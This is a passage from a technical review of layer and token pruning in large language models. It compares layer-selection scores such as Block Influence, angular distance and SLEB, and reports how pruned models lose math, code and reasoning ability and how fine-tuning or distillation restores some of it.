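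Even measures of the same kind are sensitive to different things. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports both effective rank and the participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ², because effective rank is sensitive to the many weak directions and the participation ratio to the few strong ones. *KiteNorm* (2026), which studies post-norm transformers, found that different measures of collapse behaved similarly in practice. That is plausible when collapse is severe, since the measures must agree when the tokens are nearly identical. When collapse is partial, average similarity alone is a poor guide to how much information the tokens still carry.

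### When similarity helps

Most researchers treat oversmoothing as a defect, and Masumura and Taki's results offer some support for this. They passed a running average of earlier layers' attention scores to each layer, which removed the peak at similarity 1 and lowered GPT-2 Medium's perplexity from 20.85 to 19.61.

Zhang and Papyan made tokens more similar while also improving their models. They replaced some attention heads with Laplacian heads, which output the difference between a token and its attention-weighted average. In the two-token example, such a head produces 0.3(x − y) for the first token and 0.3(y − x) for the second. These outputs sum to zero, so the head can shrink or enlarge the difference between the tokens without changing their mean. The learned weights determine whether the difference shrinks or grows.

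With three of twelve heads replaced in every layer, ViT-B's ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.5% to 82.7%, and the tokens of each image became more alike. Greater similarity makes sense for classification because all patches of a picture of a dog should lead to the same answer. A language model has to predict a different next token at most positions, so making all its tokens alike would ruin its predictions. Zhang and Papyan found a more selective change in a 1.45-billion-parameter language model. The representations occupied fewer directions, and those that preceded the same next token became easier to separate from the rest. Prediction loss fell slightly, from 0.685 to 0.679 bits per byte of text.

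Neither experiment isolates similarity as the cause, since both change how attention works. More smoothing was also not always better. Replacing all twelve heads in ViT-B made its tokens more alike than replacing three, but its ImageNet accuracy was 82.3%. Whether smoothing helps seems to depend on whether the task needs the variation it discards.

### Similar tokens and dispensable tokens

Whether a token can be pruned at a given layer depends on whether later layers still use it, not on how similar it is to other tokens. In "The capital of France is", the last token may have picked up the relevant information from "France" by the middle layers. If no later layer uses "France", dropping it at that point would not affect the output, even if its vector is still unlike every other.

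Conversely, a token can resemble its neighbors and still matter. In a long number, two digits may have nearly parallel representations whose small difference determines the answer. Even an exact duplicate affects attention. If a query gives equal scores to three tokens and two of them are identical, the content those two have in common receives two-thirds of the attention. Dropping one of the two reduces that to half.

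Csordás and colleagues skipped late layers for earlier tokens but kept those tokens in the sequence, where later tokens could still attend to them. This is a milder change than removing the tokens, so their results don't show that the model can do without them.

Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Saliency-driven Dynamic Token Pruning for Large Language Models*, measured how strongly the output depends on each token at each depth. With x for a token's representation at some layer and T for the output of the whole network, the saliency score is

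saliency = (∂T/∂x) · x

To a first approximation, saliency is how much the output would change if the representation shrank to zero. They computed it for Llama 2 7B on Dolly, a collection of written instructions and answers, and called a token important if its saliency exceeded 10% of the highest value in that layer. Few tokens were important, and their number fell with depth. Tokens redundant in an early layer mostly stayed redundant in later ones.

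Some of this growing sparsity is inevitable, because only the last token's vector produces the next prediction after the top layer. The threshold may also exaggerate it. If the highest saliency rises from 10 to 40 while another token's stays at 3, that token changes from important to redundant without losing any influence. A gradient also describes only small changes, so it can be a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed entirely. The pruning method Tao and colleagues built on these scores removed 65% of input tokens in stages and hardly changed average accuracy on eight short tasks, which is a more direct sign that many tokens were dispensable.

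Low saliency also doesn't show why a token has stopped mattering. Other tokens may have absorbed its information, the task may never have required it, or the model may have failed to pass it on. Lee calls this last failure over-squashing, in which too much information has to fit into a vector of fixed size. It is most serious for the last token, which has to draw on the whole prompt. If a token's information was lost this way, dropping the token is safe only in the sense that the unpruned model would have made the same mistake.

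The finding that redundant tokens stay redundant is the more useful one for pruning, because a token dropped at one layer is unavailable to all later layers. If tokens often became important again, removing them early would be risky however low they scored at the time. But the finding comes from one older model with 32 layers. The deeper layers of a model such as Qwen 3 32B, which combines information across tokens later, could well need tokens that seemed unimportant early on.

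## Choosing which layers to remove

There are about 10.5 million ways to remove 8 layers from a 32-layer model, far too many to test. Researchers therefore score the layers on a small set of texts, called calibration data, and use the scores to decide which to delete. Some scores measure how much a layer changes the representation, and others measure how much worse the model predicts text without that layer.

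### Scoring by similarity

The best-known similarity score is Block Influence, which Men, Xu and colleagues introduced in *ShortGPT* (2024). It is one minus the cosine similarity between the representations that enter and leave a layer, averaged over tokens and texts:

BI(l) = 1 − average of cos(h(l), h(l+1))

The pruning algorithm is short:

1. Run the intact model on the calibration data and record the representations at every layer.
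2. Compute the Block Influence of each layer.
3. Delete the n layers with the lowest values.

This takes a single run over the texts, but the algorithm doesn't test the model after the layers are removed. Deleting 10 of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B left it with 92% of its average score on 13 tests, and deleting a similar share of Llama 2 7B left 86%. Both figures slightly overstate how much performance the models kept, because the intact models did no better than guessing on two of the tests, so pruning couldn't be expected to lower those scores.

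Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, look for a block of consecutive layers instead. They use the angular distance between the representation that enters the block and the one that leaves it:

d = arccos(cos(h(l), h(l+n))) / π

They measure it only at the last token of each text, since under a causal mask no other token's representation depends on the whole text. The algorithm is:

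1. Fix the number n of layers to remove.
2. For every possible starting layer l, compute the average angular distance between h(l) and h(l+n).
3. Take the l with the smallest distance, delete layers l to l+n−1, and feed h(l) straight into layer l+n.
4. If necessary, fine-tune the shortened model briefly, which Gromov and colleagues call healing.

For a single pair of vectors, the two scores always agree on the order but use different scales:

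| Cosine | Angle | Block Influence | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 11.5° | 0.02 | 0.064 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.10 | 0.144 |

Block Influence grows roughly with the square of the angle, so it gives large angles more weight than angular distance does. The two measures can rank layers differently after averaging over texts. Suppose layer A has a cosine of 0.98 on every text, while layer B has 0.90 on a quarter of the texts and 1 on the rest. Layer A has the lower average Block Influence (0.02 against 0.025), but layer B has the lower average angular distance (0.036 against 0.064). Pruning by Block Influence is therefore more likely to keep a layer that does a lot on a few texts.

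Measuring across a whole block probably matters more than the choice of formula. If eight layers each have a cosine of 0.98, each has a Block Influence of 0.02, but the cosine across the block depends on how their changes combine. If each layer turns the representation in a new direction, at right angles to everything before it, the cosine across the block is 0.98⁸, or 0.85. If all eight turn it the same way, the angles add up to 92 degrees and the cosine is slightly below zero.

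### Scoring by loss

Song, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *SLEB*, tried a cosine score on OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B, two older models, and perplexity rose sharply. They argue that a small change in an early layer can grow as later layers build on it. Their own algorithm measures the damage directly:

1. Delete one layer, measure the prediction loss on the calibration data, and put the layer back. Do this for every layer.
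2. Permanently delete the layer whose absence gave the lowest loss.
3. Repeat both steps on the shortened model until n layers are gone.

Removing 7 of 32 layers this way takes 32 + 31 + … + 26 = 203 measurements. The repetition is necessary because a layer can become important once its neighbors are gone. When Song and colleagues ranked the layers of OPT-6.7B only once, the seven best candidates for removal were layers 3 to 8 and 10. Removing any one of them did little harm, but removing all seven, which are nearly consecutive, damaged the model badly. When they measured again after each removal, they chose layers 3, 6, 7, 11, 18, 24 and 30 instead, and perplexity stayed much lower.

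Loss-based and similarity-based methods can choose quite different layers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PCC*, list the choices for several models. In Llama 3 8B, SLEB, which uses loss, removes layers 9 to 12, 23, 25 and 26, whereas LLM-Streamline, which uses cosine similarity, removes layers 23 to 29. Part of this difference arises because LLM-Streamline considers only consecutive layers.

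Researchers disagree on whether the deleted layers should be consecutive. Song and colleagues tried every consecutive run in the OPT models and found that even the best one raised perplexity a lot. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Scalpel*, argue that scattered deletions disrupt the flow of information, and search only for consecutive layers. They give each layer a gate m between 0 and 1 and replace its output with

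m · (layer output) + (1 − m) · (layer input)

The gates follow a smooth curve that dips to zero over n neighboring layers. Gradient descent moves the dip up or down the stack to match the original model's output probabilities as closely as possible. Lu and colleagues then fine-tune the two layers on either side of the gap, while Song and colleagues do no training. Both approaches may be right, since one gap is probably easier to repair than five.

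### Removing only the attention

Removing a layer's attention sublayer can do less harm than removing its feed-forward sublayer. Men and colleagues found that deleting the feed-forward sublayer from the last layer of Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 12.35, while deleting the attention sublayer raised it only to 7.65. They suspect that the last feed-forward sublayer works as part of the output classifier. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) reports a similar difference when more sublayers are removed from the top of the stack. Removing a third of Llama 2 13B's attention sublayers made it 18% faster and lowered its average score by 1.8%, while removing feed-forward sublayers did much more harm.

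The most dispensable attention sublayers are mostly in late layers. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) ranks the attention sublayers of Llama 3.1 70B, and the 39 it ranks as most dispensable are all in the upper half of the model's 80 layers. (A table heading reverses the order, but the text is clear.) *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) reports that removing attention from the top 30% of layers sometimes had little effect, but that starting from a lower layer had a much larger effect. These results fit the finding by Csordás and colleagues that late layers hardly affect the predictions for later tokens.

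Attention sinks may explain part of the pattern. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing attention heads with a high sink score, which attend mostly to the first token, barely reduces performance. These heads are concentrated in the deeper layers.

Removing attention sublayers saves more when the prompt is long. In Llama 3 8B, attention accounts for about 42 million of a layer's 218 million weights but for all of its KV cache. With a prompt of 100,000 tokens, removing 8 attention sublayers cuts the data read per decoding step by 3.9 GB, compared with 6.8 GB for 8 whole layers. With a very short prompt, removing the 8 attention sublayers cuts the data read by only about 4%.

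### How many layers can go

Gromov and colleagues tested how many layers they could prune from seven models from 2023: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen with 7 and 14 billion, Mistral 7B and Phi-2. For each number of layers to remove, they deleted the block of that length with the smallest angular distance, then healed the model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text from the C4 dataset. They used QLoRA, which stores the model's weights in 4 bits and trains only small added matrices. Llama 2 was originally trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, so healing added less than 0.02%.

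On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to chance. The drop came at 45 to 55% of layers removed for Llama 2, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for Qwen. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, followed the same pattern. With healing, slightly more layers could be removed before accuracy collapsed on these tests.

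Healing made much more difference to the prediction loss. Without healing, the loss jumped toward the level of random guessing at about the same point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. With healing, it rose slowly and smoothly, and in Llama 2 70B this continued until at least 80% of the layers had been removed. A healed model can therefore still predict web text fairly well even when it answers MMLU questions at random.

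Other abilities declined from the start. In Llama 2 70B, any amount of pruning lowered accuracy on GSM8K math problems and on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Gromov and colleagues suggested that the deep layers might be needed for reasoning, or that errors might accumulate when a model writes many tokens before it answers. To test these explanations, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU. Accuracy again stayed flat at first, which favors the first explanation. But the intact model scored only about 43% in this format, compared with 69% without written reasoning, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

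In most of these models, the deeper layers were the most similar to one another, except for blocks that included the last layer. Late layers score as more similar partly because the residual stream grows with depth, so each layer changes its direction less. Gromov and colleagues therefore tried simply deleting the n layers just below the last one, a rule that requires no measurement. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy soon fell to near chance without healing. With healing, the rule performed nearly as well as the angular-distance rule on MMLU, BoolQ and prediction loss.

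They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch where layers were removed and doesn't teach the model anything new. The result is also a reason to doubt comparisons between selection rules in unhealed models, since a little training may remove most of the difference.

### Where cosine similarity fails

Ranking layers by cosine similarity can fail suddenly on newer models. In *SimDiff*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama 3.1 8B without healing and tested it on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 34%. The intact model scored 62.8%. Removing six layers chosen by Block Influence, which uses cosine similarity, lowered the score to 52.8%, and removing eight lowered it to 36.8%.

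A weakness of cosine similarity is that it ignores length. Suppose the stream has norm 10 and a layer adds a vector of norm 10 in the same direction. The layer's Block Influence is zero, but removing it changes how much later layers turn the stream. A later layer that adds an orthogonal vector of norm 5 turns the stream by 14 degrees when the first layer is present and by 27 degrees when it isn't.

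SimDiff therefore combines Block Influence with the size of the change, D. In one version, called MSSD, D is the average squared length of h(l+1) − h(l), which gives occasional large changes a lot of weight. In the other, MASD, it is the average absolute change of a single entry. The importance of layer l is

I(l) = α / (1 + e^(−D)) + (1 − α) · BI(l) / 2

where a search on 100 text samples finds the α that gives the lowest perplexity.

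After eight layers were removed, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.0% with SimDiff and 36.8% with Block Influence. After six, the two rules scored almost the same. After twelve, the MSSD version of SimDiff scored 38.8%, about the same as Block Influence's 38.7%, while the MASD version scored 41.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that important layers make rare but decisive corrections, which MSSD should detect and cosine can miss. Their results don't establish this, because the MSSD and MASD versions had identical scores on every test after eight and after ten deletions. The two versions evidently removed the same layers, so MSSD's special sensitivity to rare, large changes can't explain the gain.

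The pattern of redundancy also differs between model families. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the representations entering every pair of layers and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.45 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.62 in Qwen3-8B. In Llama, mainly nearby layers were similar, while in Qwen the similarity extended across much of the stack. Gromov and colleagues had already noticed regions of high similarity among the early layers of the first Qwen models, which also collapsed soonest as layers were removed.

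LoRP, the method of Yun and colleagues, sorts a model's layers into two to four clusters, using more clusters when the layers are more similar on average. It deletes from each cluster the layer that most resembles the others. If more layers need to be removed, it takes them from the cluster whose remaining layers are most similar. It never deletes the first or last layer. When set to delete seven layers, it removed layers 10 and 22 to 27 from Llama 3.1 8B, and layers 3, 11, 20 and 29 to 32 from Qwen3-8B.

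Qwen did better when the deletions were spread out. Its average accuracy on nine tests fell from 68.1% to 56.7% with LoRP and to 51.5% with Block Influence, and its perplexity was 28 with LoRP and 263 with Block Influence. In Llama, the two rules gave almost the same accuracy (57.2% and 57.1%). Yun and colleagues chose the number of clusters partly from results on the same models, which may favor LoRP, but they report that their thresholds also worked for Gemma 2 9B, which they had held out.

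### Changing the calibration objective

These rules all assume that certain layers of a model are redundant and that a good enough score will identify them. Kim, Yun and colleagues tested this assumption in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They removed 7 or 9 layers using seven search algorithms, ranging from a one-time ranking to evolutionary search. They ran each algorithm separately for two objectives, low perplexity on C4 and a high likelihood margin for the correct answers to commonsense questions.

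The objective changed which layers went. Minimizing perplexity mostly removed runs of middle-to-late layers, while the commonsense objective led to more scattered deletions. The effect on perplexity could be enormous, as in Qwen3 8B after a one-time ranking and nine deletions:

| Objective | Average perplexity | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Low perplexity on C4 | 32.4 | 54.7% |
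| Correct commonsense answers | 54,071 | 53.3% |

The model in the last row can hardly predict ordinary text, yet it answers the test questions nearly as well as the model in the row above. The claim in the study's full title, that calibration matters more than search, holds for perplexity but not for accuracy. Changing the calibration objective shifted average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search algorithm shifted it by up to 7.5.

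More elaborate searches weren't reliably worth the extra time either. On Llama 3 8B, a one-time ranking of the layers took 9 minutes and gave 58.0% accuracy. Bayesian optimization took 71 minutes and gave 60.9%, and beam search took almost four hours and gave 60.1%.

Kim and colleagues changed the texts and the objective together and used a single random seed, so their results can't separate the two influences. LoRP removed the same layers whether Yun and colleagues calibrated it on C4 or WikiText-2, and with anything from 32 to 512 samples. This hints that what one measures may matter more than the texts used. But both datasets consist of ordinary prose, and calibrating on commonsense questions might have led to different layers being removed.

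Results can also depend on details of the setup. For Llama 3.1 8B with seven layers removed, Yun and colleagues report an average perplexity of 679 for SLEB, while Kim and colleagues report about 20 for a greedy procedure of the same kind. The averages cover slightly different texts, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Some features of redundancy seem to depend on the model. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) reports that studies of Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi-2 and DeepSeek models often find the most redundancy in the middle-to-late layers, whereas in image transformers the pattern varies with architecture, training and size. Models also differ in how many layers they can lose under the same pruning procedure. Llama 2 could lose more than twice as large a share of its layers as Qwen before MMLU accuracy collapsed.

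The exact list of redundant layers depends on the search algorithm. When the objective was low perplexity, pairs of algorithms agreed on average on only 36% of the layers that either one removed from Qwen3 8B. Even so, for a given number of deletions, the accuracies of the pruned models were within about 6 points of each other. Many different sets of layers seem to be removable from a model with about the same effect, and the size of those sets depends on the task. For example, roughly half of Llama 2 70B's 80 layers are redundant when judged by MMLU, but none are when judged by GSM8K.

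### Measured speedups

If a model's layers accounted for all of its running time, removing n of L layers would make it faster by a factor of L/(L − n). Measured speedups come fairly close to this limit. None of the models in the table was healed.

| Study | Model | Layers removed | What the study timed | Limit | Measured | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, quantized | 5 of 32 | Throughput | 1.19× | 1.10× | 43.2%, 43.2% (MMLU) |
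| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 6 of 32 | Mostly decoding | 1.23× | 1.17× | 62.8%, 53.0% (eight tests) |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 of 32 | Mostly decoding | 1.60× | 1.49× | 62.8%, 38.8% (eight tests) |
| Yun and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 11 of 40 | Prefill | 1.38× | 1.36× | 71.2%, 52.8% (nine tests) |
| Yun and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 15 of 40 | Prefill | 1.60× | 1.56× | 71.2%, 48.1% (nine tests) |

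Part of the shortfall comes from work outside the layers. For every token it generates, Llama 3.1 8B multiplies by an output matrix of about 525 million weights, however many layers remain. Reading this matrix lowers the maximum speedup after deleting twelve layers from 1.60 to about 1.54.

Guessing would score about 36% on those nine tests, and removing 11 layers from Qwen3-14B roughly halves its lead over that score. The pruned model still has 11.1 billion parameters, yet the intact Qwen3-8B scored 68.1% on the same tests. Anyone who can use Qwen3-8B therefore has little reason to prune Qwen3-14B this heavily without healing it.

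## What layer-pruned models lose, and what fine-tuning restores

Researchers mostly judge pruned models by multiple-choice tests, which make layer pruning look safer than it is because a pruned model can often still pick the right answer from a list after losing the ability to generate it.

### Picking an answer and writing one

Most multiple-choice tests take the option the model gives the highest probability, such as one of the letters A to D, as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model gives A 0.5% and the other letters 0.1% each, with the rest on other words. Pruning can halve all four numbers and change the most likely word, and the answer is still marked correct. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) found this pattern in a pruned model. The most probable tokens changed a lot, but the option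 letters were usually far down the list, where probabilities shifted less, and the highest-ranked letter often stayed the same.

To write a good answer, a model must rank an acceptable token first at every step. If each of 200 tokens independently has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, the whole answer succeeds 82% of the time. At 99% per token, that falls to 13%. Real models sometimes correct their own mistakes, so this calculation overstates the effect, but it shows how slight damage per token can ruin a long answer.

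The measured damage from removing layers depends on the test format, even when the questions are the same. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in two ways: by the likelihood they assigned to the answer options and by the answers they generated. Likelihood scoring greatly understated the damage from removing middle and deep layers.

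In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) set half of the weights in Qwen3-8B to zero. They then tracked questions that the intact model had answered correctly both by choosing from four options and by writing the answer. For 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English, the pruned model could still choose the right option but no longer wrote the answer. The first token of the right answer had typically dropped from the most likely to the third or fourth most likely. Across nine languages, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always wrote its most likely token. But the share of questions it answered correctly in at least one of ten random samples hardly changed (57.0% before pruning, 56.3% after), so the pruned model had evidently kept most of the knowledge.

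Wen and colleagues removed individual weights, however, and removing whole layers seems to do deeper damage. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave pruned models problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and compared only the probabilities of the ten digits. This amounts to a multiple-choice test with ten options, so neither long answers nor competition from other words can explain a failure. When a quarter of the layers were removed, accuracy averaged 29% across three model families, compared with 10% for guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60% intact and 50% after pruning and fine-tuning. Some of the loss in math therefore comes from a reduced ability to do basic arithmetic.

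### Math, code and summaries

Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from four instruction-tuned models, using Block Influence to choose which ones, then fine-tuned the pruned models on answers generated by the intact models. The table gives retention, which is the pruned model's score divided by the intact model's. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test programming, and XSum tests summarization.

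| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9% | 25.9% | 38.9% | 29.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 39.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.5% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 39.8% | 86.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1% | 39.5% | 50.9% | 71.5% | 6.6% |

Random guessing would score about 32% on the multiple-choice tests, which inflates retention in that column. Measured from that baseline, Llama's retention is about 83%, still well above its retention in math or code. Summarization held up in every model except Mistral, so producing long text does not by itself make a task vulnerable to pruning. Math and code also require exact intermediate steps.

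The errors layer-pruned models make are often elementary. One miscalculated 32 × 6 as 364 and then 364 × 7 as 2448 while working out how many eggs 32 chickens lay. Another closed a square bracket with a round one, so its program couldn't run. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers, the deletions that hurt math most in Qwen and Llama left the text largely fluent. A reader who checks only whether a pruned model writes well could easily miss this damage.

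Removing fewer layers lowers scores much less. With two of its 32 layers removed and the same kind of fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B kept 93% of its GSM8K score and 73% of its MBPP+ score. But it ran only about 1.13 times as fast as the unpruned model, compared with 1.3 times with eight layers removed.

### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models usually become more accurate when they write more before answering, an effect called test-time scaling. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still happens after removing one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on written-out reasoning. They selected layers by Block Influence, deleted them from the top, or merged neighboring layers. They then let the models write between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning on contest math and graduate-level science questions.

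Qwen3-8B still gained from longer reasoning after one layer was removed, but with two or three removed, its accuracy dropped sharply and barely improved with more tokens. In s1.1-7B, removing one layer did substantial harm, and after two were removed, longer reasoning no longer helped. Sampling up to 32 separate answers didn't close the gap either.

Wang and colleagues also write that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME, the high-school math contest, collapses after one layer is deleted, but their evidence for severe damage is much stronger at two layers. In a later experiment, the model with one layer missing solved 48% of the problems with 8,192 tokens, averaged over the three pruning methods. The test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points.

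Many of the failures were loops, which Wang and colleagues defined as answers that repeat some sequence of 30 tokens or words at least ten times. Removing one layer, chosen by Block Influence, raised the share of looping answers from Qwen3-8B from 10% to 40%, and removing two raised it to 100%. Strongly penalizing repeated tokens cut the AIME score of the model missing one layer from 48% to 12%, perhaps because correct math also repeats symbols and numbers.

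Fine-tuning on 10,000 math solutions nearly eliminated the loops but didn't restore test-time scaling, and the gap to the intact model grew as the models wrote more. After fine-tuning on reasoning examples, the pruned s1.1-7B checked its results and backtracked about as often as it had before pruning, but it still split problems into subgoals less often. A fine-tuned model can therefore show much of the behavior of careful reasoning and still get the answer wrong.

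### Six capabilities in four small models

Dhoka and colleagues measured a wider range of abilities, chosen for models that act as agents:

- function calling (choosing a function and its arguments)
- structured output (writing JSON, a data format, that fits a given template)
- instruction following
- math, on GSM8K
- knowledge, on MMLU
- refusal

One study used Block Influence to choose which layers to remove from Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-2-1B. Llama and OLMo each lost 2 of 16 layers, Qwen 7 of 28, and SmolLM2 4 of 24. The researchers chose these numbers so that the damage would be large but still measurable, since removing four layers from Llama had reduced five of the six abilities to chance. Because the fraction of layers removed varied across models, the results show which abilities fail first within each model, but not which model withstands pruning best.

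The table gives retention after pruning, after healing on 1 million tokens, and after healing on 4.48 million.

| Ability | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.00, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.00, 0.54, 0.62 | 0.05, 0.93, 0.77 | 0.04, 0.97, 0.98 |
| Math | 0.07, 0.38, 0.58 | 0.00, 0.21, 0.29 | 0.06, 0.15, 0.34 | 0.02, 0.21, 0.37 |
| Structured output | 0.06, 1.49, 1.33 | 0.04, 0.73, 0.75 | 0.21, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.49, 0.77, 0.86 |
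| Instruction following | 0.43, 0.67, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.58, 0.59 | 0.33, 0.70, 0.77 | 0.66, 0.71, 0.73 |
| Knowledge | 0.76, 1.15, 1.15 | 0.57, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.87, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.72, 0.81, 0.80 |

Function calling and math collapsed in every model. Knowledge seems to have survived, as does refusal, which kept 0.75 to 0.85 of its score, but guessing earns points on both tests. Dhoka and colleagues correct for this with

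corrected retention = (pruned score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

Qwen's knowledge score fell from 0.58 to about 0.33, a retention of 0.57. Guessing among four options scores 0.25, and subtracting that from both scores gives a corrected retention of 0.08/0.33, or 0.24. The corrected retention is 0.68 for SmolLM2, 0.09 for OLMo and −0.05 for Llama, which did no better than guessing. The figures for Llama and OLMo are uncertain because the intact models scored only 0.32 and 0.36, close to the guessing score.

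The correction also weakens the claim that abilities break in the same order in every model. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all rankings agree and 0 if they don't agree at all, falls from 0.92 to 0.62. Function calling and math are still always among the worst affected.

Function calling and math recovered very differently. After pruning, software could parse only 6% of Llama's function calls and none of Qwen's. Healing quickly fixed the formatting, and after a million tokens function calling was back to at least 0.88 in three of the four models, while math had reached only 0.15 to 0.38. Extending healing to 4.48 million tokens mainly improved math, though it still scored 0.58 or below. Longer healing could also do harm, as with SmolLM2's function calling, which dropped from 0.93 to 0.77.

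Retention above 1, as in Llama's structured output, means that healing taught the model a format it had handled poorly even before pruning. The healing data resembled the tests, and the math examples came from GSM8K's training problems, so recovery may well be worse on less familiar tasks. Dhoka and colleagues tested only small models, on English data, with a single pruning criterion. With 150 to 300 questions per test, each score is uncertain by about 0.1. The larger models in the other two studies also lost reasoning ability, which makes the math result more credible than the exact order of the other tasks.

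### How healing works

Healing methods differ in which weights they train and what they train them to produce. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here r is the rank, which is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the correction. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, B and A together have 131,072 trainable numbers, 0.8% of the number in W. This makes it feasible to adjust every layer on a modest machine. Dhoka and colleagues did much of their healing on laptop GPUs.

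They also tried training all the weights of the last three layers instead of using LoRA, leaving the other layers unchanged. With the same data, this did about as well as LoRA on Llama, but average retention on the other three models was 0.05 to 0.18 lower than with LoRA (counting values above 1 as 1). This may be because LoRA can adjust the layers right next to the removed ones, while the last layers can only compensate for the damage later in the network. The two methods also used different learning rates, which may explain part of the difference.

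Dhoka and colleagues and Shrestha and colleagues both trained the pruned model on the intact model's answers to a set of prompts. The pruned model then only has to recover its old behavior, without also learning another writer's style. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the original answers in the Dolci dataset with self-generated ones raised average retention on the four generation tests from 32% to 63%. More than half of this gain came from XSum, where retention rose from 7% to 75%. On GSM8K, it rose from 47% to 76%.

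Distillation gives the pruned model more information per token. A written answer shows only which token the intact model chose, while distillation also uses the probabilities it gave to all the others. With p for the intact model's probabilities and q for the pruned model's, training minimizes

Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

summed over the vocabulary v at each position.

In ordinary distillation, the pruned model is trained on text it didn't generate. When it generates an answer, it has to continue from its own mistakes, which weren't in its training data. On-policy distillation instead trains the pruned model on text it generates, using the intact model's probabilities to correct it token by token. *ShortOPD* (2026) tested this on models pruned in width, or in both width and depth. On-policy distillation beat ordinary distillation by 6.4 to 9.0 points on generation tests but by only 0.9 to 2.1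 points on multiple choice. This difference is consistent with accumulating errors causing much of the damage to written answers.

How much accuracy healing could restore is harder to determine. Shrestha and colleagues trained all the weights of three pruned models on self-generated solutions to GSM8K's training problems, which should favor recovery on that test. Accuracy rose from 2.1% to 65.2% for Qwen2.5 7B (89.4% before pruning) and from 0.9% to 51.5% for Llama 3.1 8B (79.3% before pruning), and it reached 11.3% for Mistral 7B (46.1% before pruning). Their lower-compute runs on general instructions did better for two of the three models, bringing Llama to 60.1% and Mistral to 18.2%. The results from GSM8K training therefore can't mark the upper limit of recovery, although the researchers read them as evidence that the gap persists even under favorable conditions.

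Reinforcement learning on math problems raised Qwen's GSM8K retention from 33% to 42% and Mistral's from 40% to 61%, but Mistral's score fell sharply when training went on too long.

Short trials can also make a slow recovery look like no recovery. Dhoka and colleagues ran 21 short trial fine-tuning runs to predict which mix of data would work best. For Qwen and SmolLM2, the trials suggested that math would hardly recover, so the planned mix gave it few tokens. But with an equal mix of all the data, math kept improving up to 4.48 million tokens, the total the planner used, including its trials. At that total, the equal mix did at least as well as every planned mix, within the margin of error.

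### A released model with a much larger budget

NVIDIA made Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth by removing half of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the pruned model by distillation on about 94 billion tokens, roughly 21,000 times as many as in the longest post-pruning fine-tuning run in the four-model study. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) report in *UNICOMP* that NVIDIA first adapted the teacher, the unpruned model, on about 100 billion tokens. They estimate the training time at 140 hours on about 256 GPUs.

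Even so, the released model shows the usual gap between knowledge and reasoning. Von Rad and colleagues found that it kept 92% of the original's score on knowledge tests but 47% on reasoning tests. The 47% overstates how much reasoning survived, because one of the three reasoning tests is multiple choice and even the original barely beat guessing on it. On the other two, GSM8K and MATH-500, the model kept an average of 29%. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further on self-generated answers, but it still reached only 23.9% on GSM8K and did not regain the original's ability to do single-digit arithmetic.

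These comparisons are partly unfair to Minitron. NVIDIA released it without instruction tuning, while the Llama model that von Rad and colleagues compared it with was instruction-tuned. Shrestha and colleagues note that NVIDIA reported better results after further training on math, code and instructions. Minitron also lost twice the share of layers that the models in their own experiments did.

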